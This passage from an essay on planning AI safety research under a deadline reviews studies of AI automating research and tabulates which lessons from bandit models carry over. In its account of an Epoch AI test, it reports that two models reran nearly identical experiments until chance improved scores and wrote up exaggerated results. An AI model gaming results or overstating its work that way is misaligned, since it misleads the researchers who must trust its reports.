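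That is strong evidence that AI can learn more from each hour of experiments when the goal is clear, but much weaker evidence about safety strategy. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how quickly they reached them, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models had no part in choosing which problems to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in any of the 540 model solutions they classified, but they found none in the human solutions either.

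*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that covered the whole research process. Two models each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups exaggerated the results, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still didn't match it.

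This test shows that a team can run many more experiments without completing many more useful rounds, because checking the results can take up the time saved. But it covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. It doesn't show that AI can't invent methods, which is doubtful given that AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics.

The third study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists about science in general. They reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, which would let them do a 40-hour week's work about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. These are the scientists' own estimates, and few of their problems resemble AI safety strategy,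 but the results suggest that AI can speed up proposing options much more than testing them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, notes that people still set the priorities of AI research and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also warns that AI development could outpace the testing of safety measures. A safety team should therefore count the decisions it can still make with checked results before the deadline. That number may rise or fall as AI improves, depending on what slows the team down, even if its forecast deadline stays the same.

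### Which lessons carry over?

The most dependable lesson from the bandit models is that evidence is valuable only if it could change a decision. This holds even when policies are harmful, studies are unreliable or people can move the deadline. The advice to explore less near the end depends on more assumptions. It applies to a team choosing between methods that are all likely to help, when each year of use brings a benefit and looking for a better method takes time away from using the current one.

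| Lesson | Does it carry over? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence only if it could change a decision | Yes | True for any horizon and any mix of benefits and harms |
| Count the remaining chances to use a result | Yes | Subtract the time needed to check and adopt it |
| Explore less as the deadline approaches | Under stated conditions | The options probably do good, their benefits build up each year, exploring delays action, and the deadline is fixed |
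| Be choosier when research gets faster | Under stated conditions | Checking and adoption speed up as well, and the deadline doesn't move closer by as much |
| Let one group explore for many | Under stated conditions | The other groups act on what it finds, including bad news |
| Never return to an abandoned approach | No | Later failures elsewhere may show that the problem is hard and the approach needed longer |
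| Use the 37% rule or Feynman's thresholds to set a date | No | They rely on known rewards and a simple, fixed set of rules |
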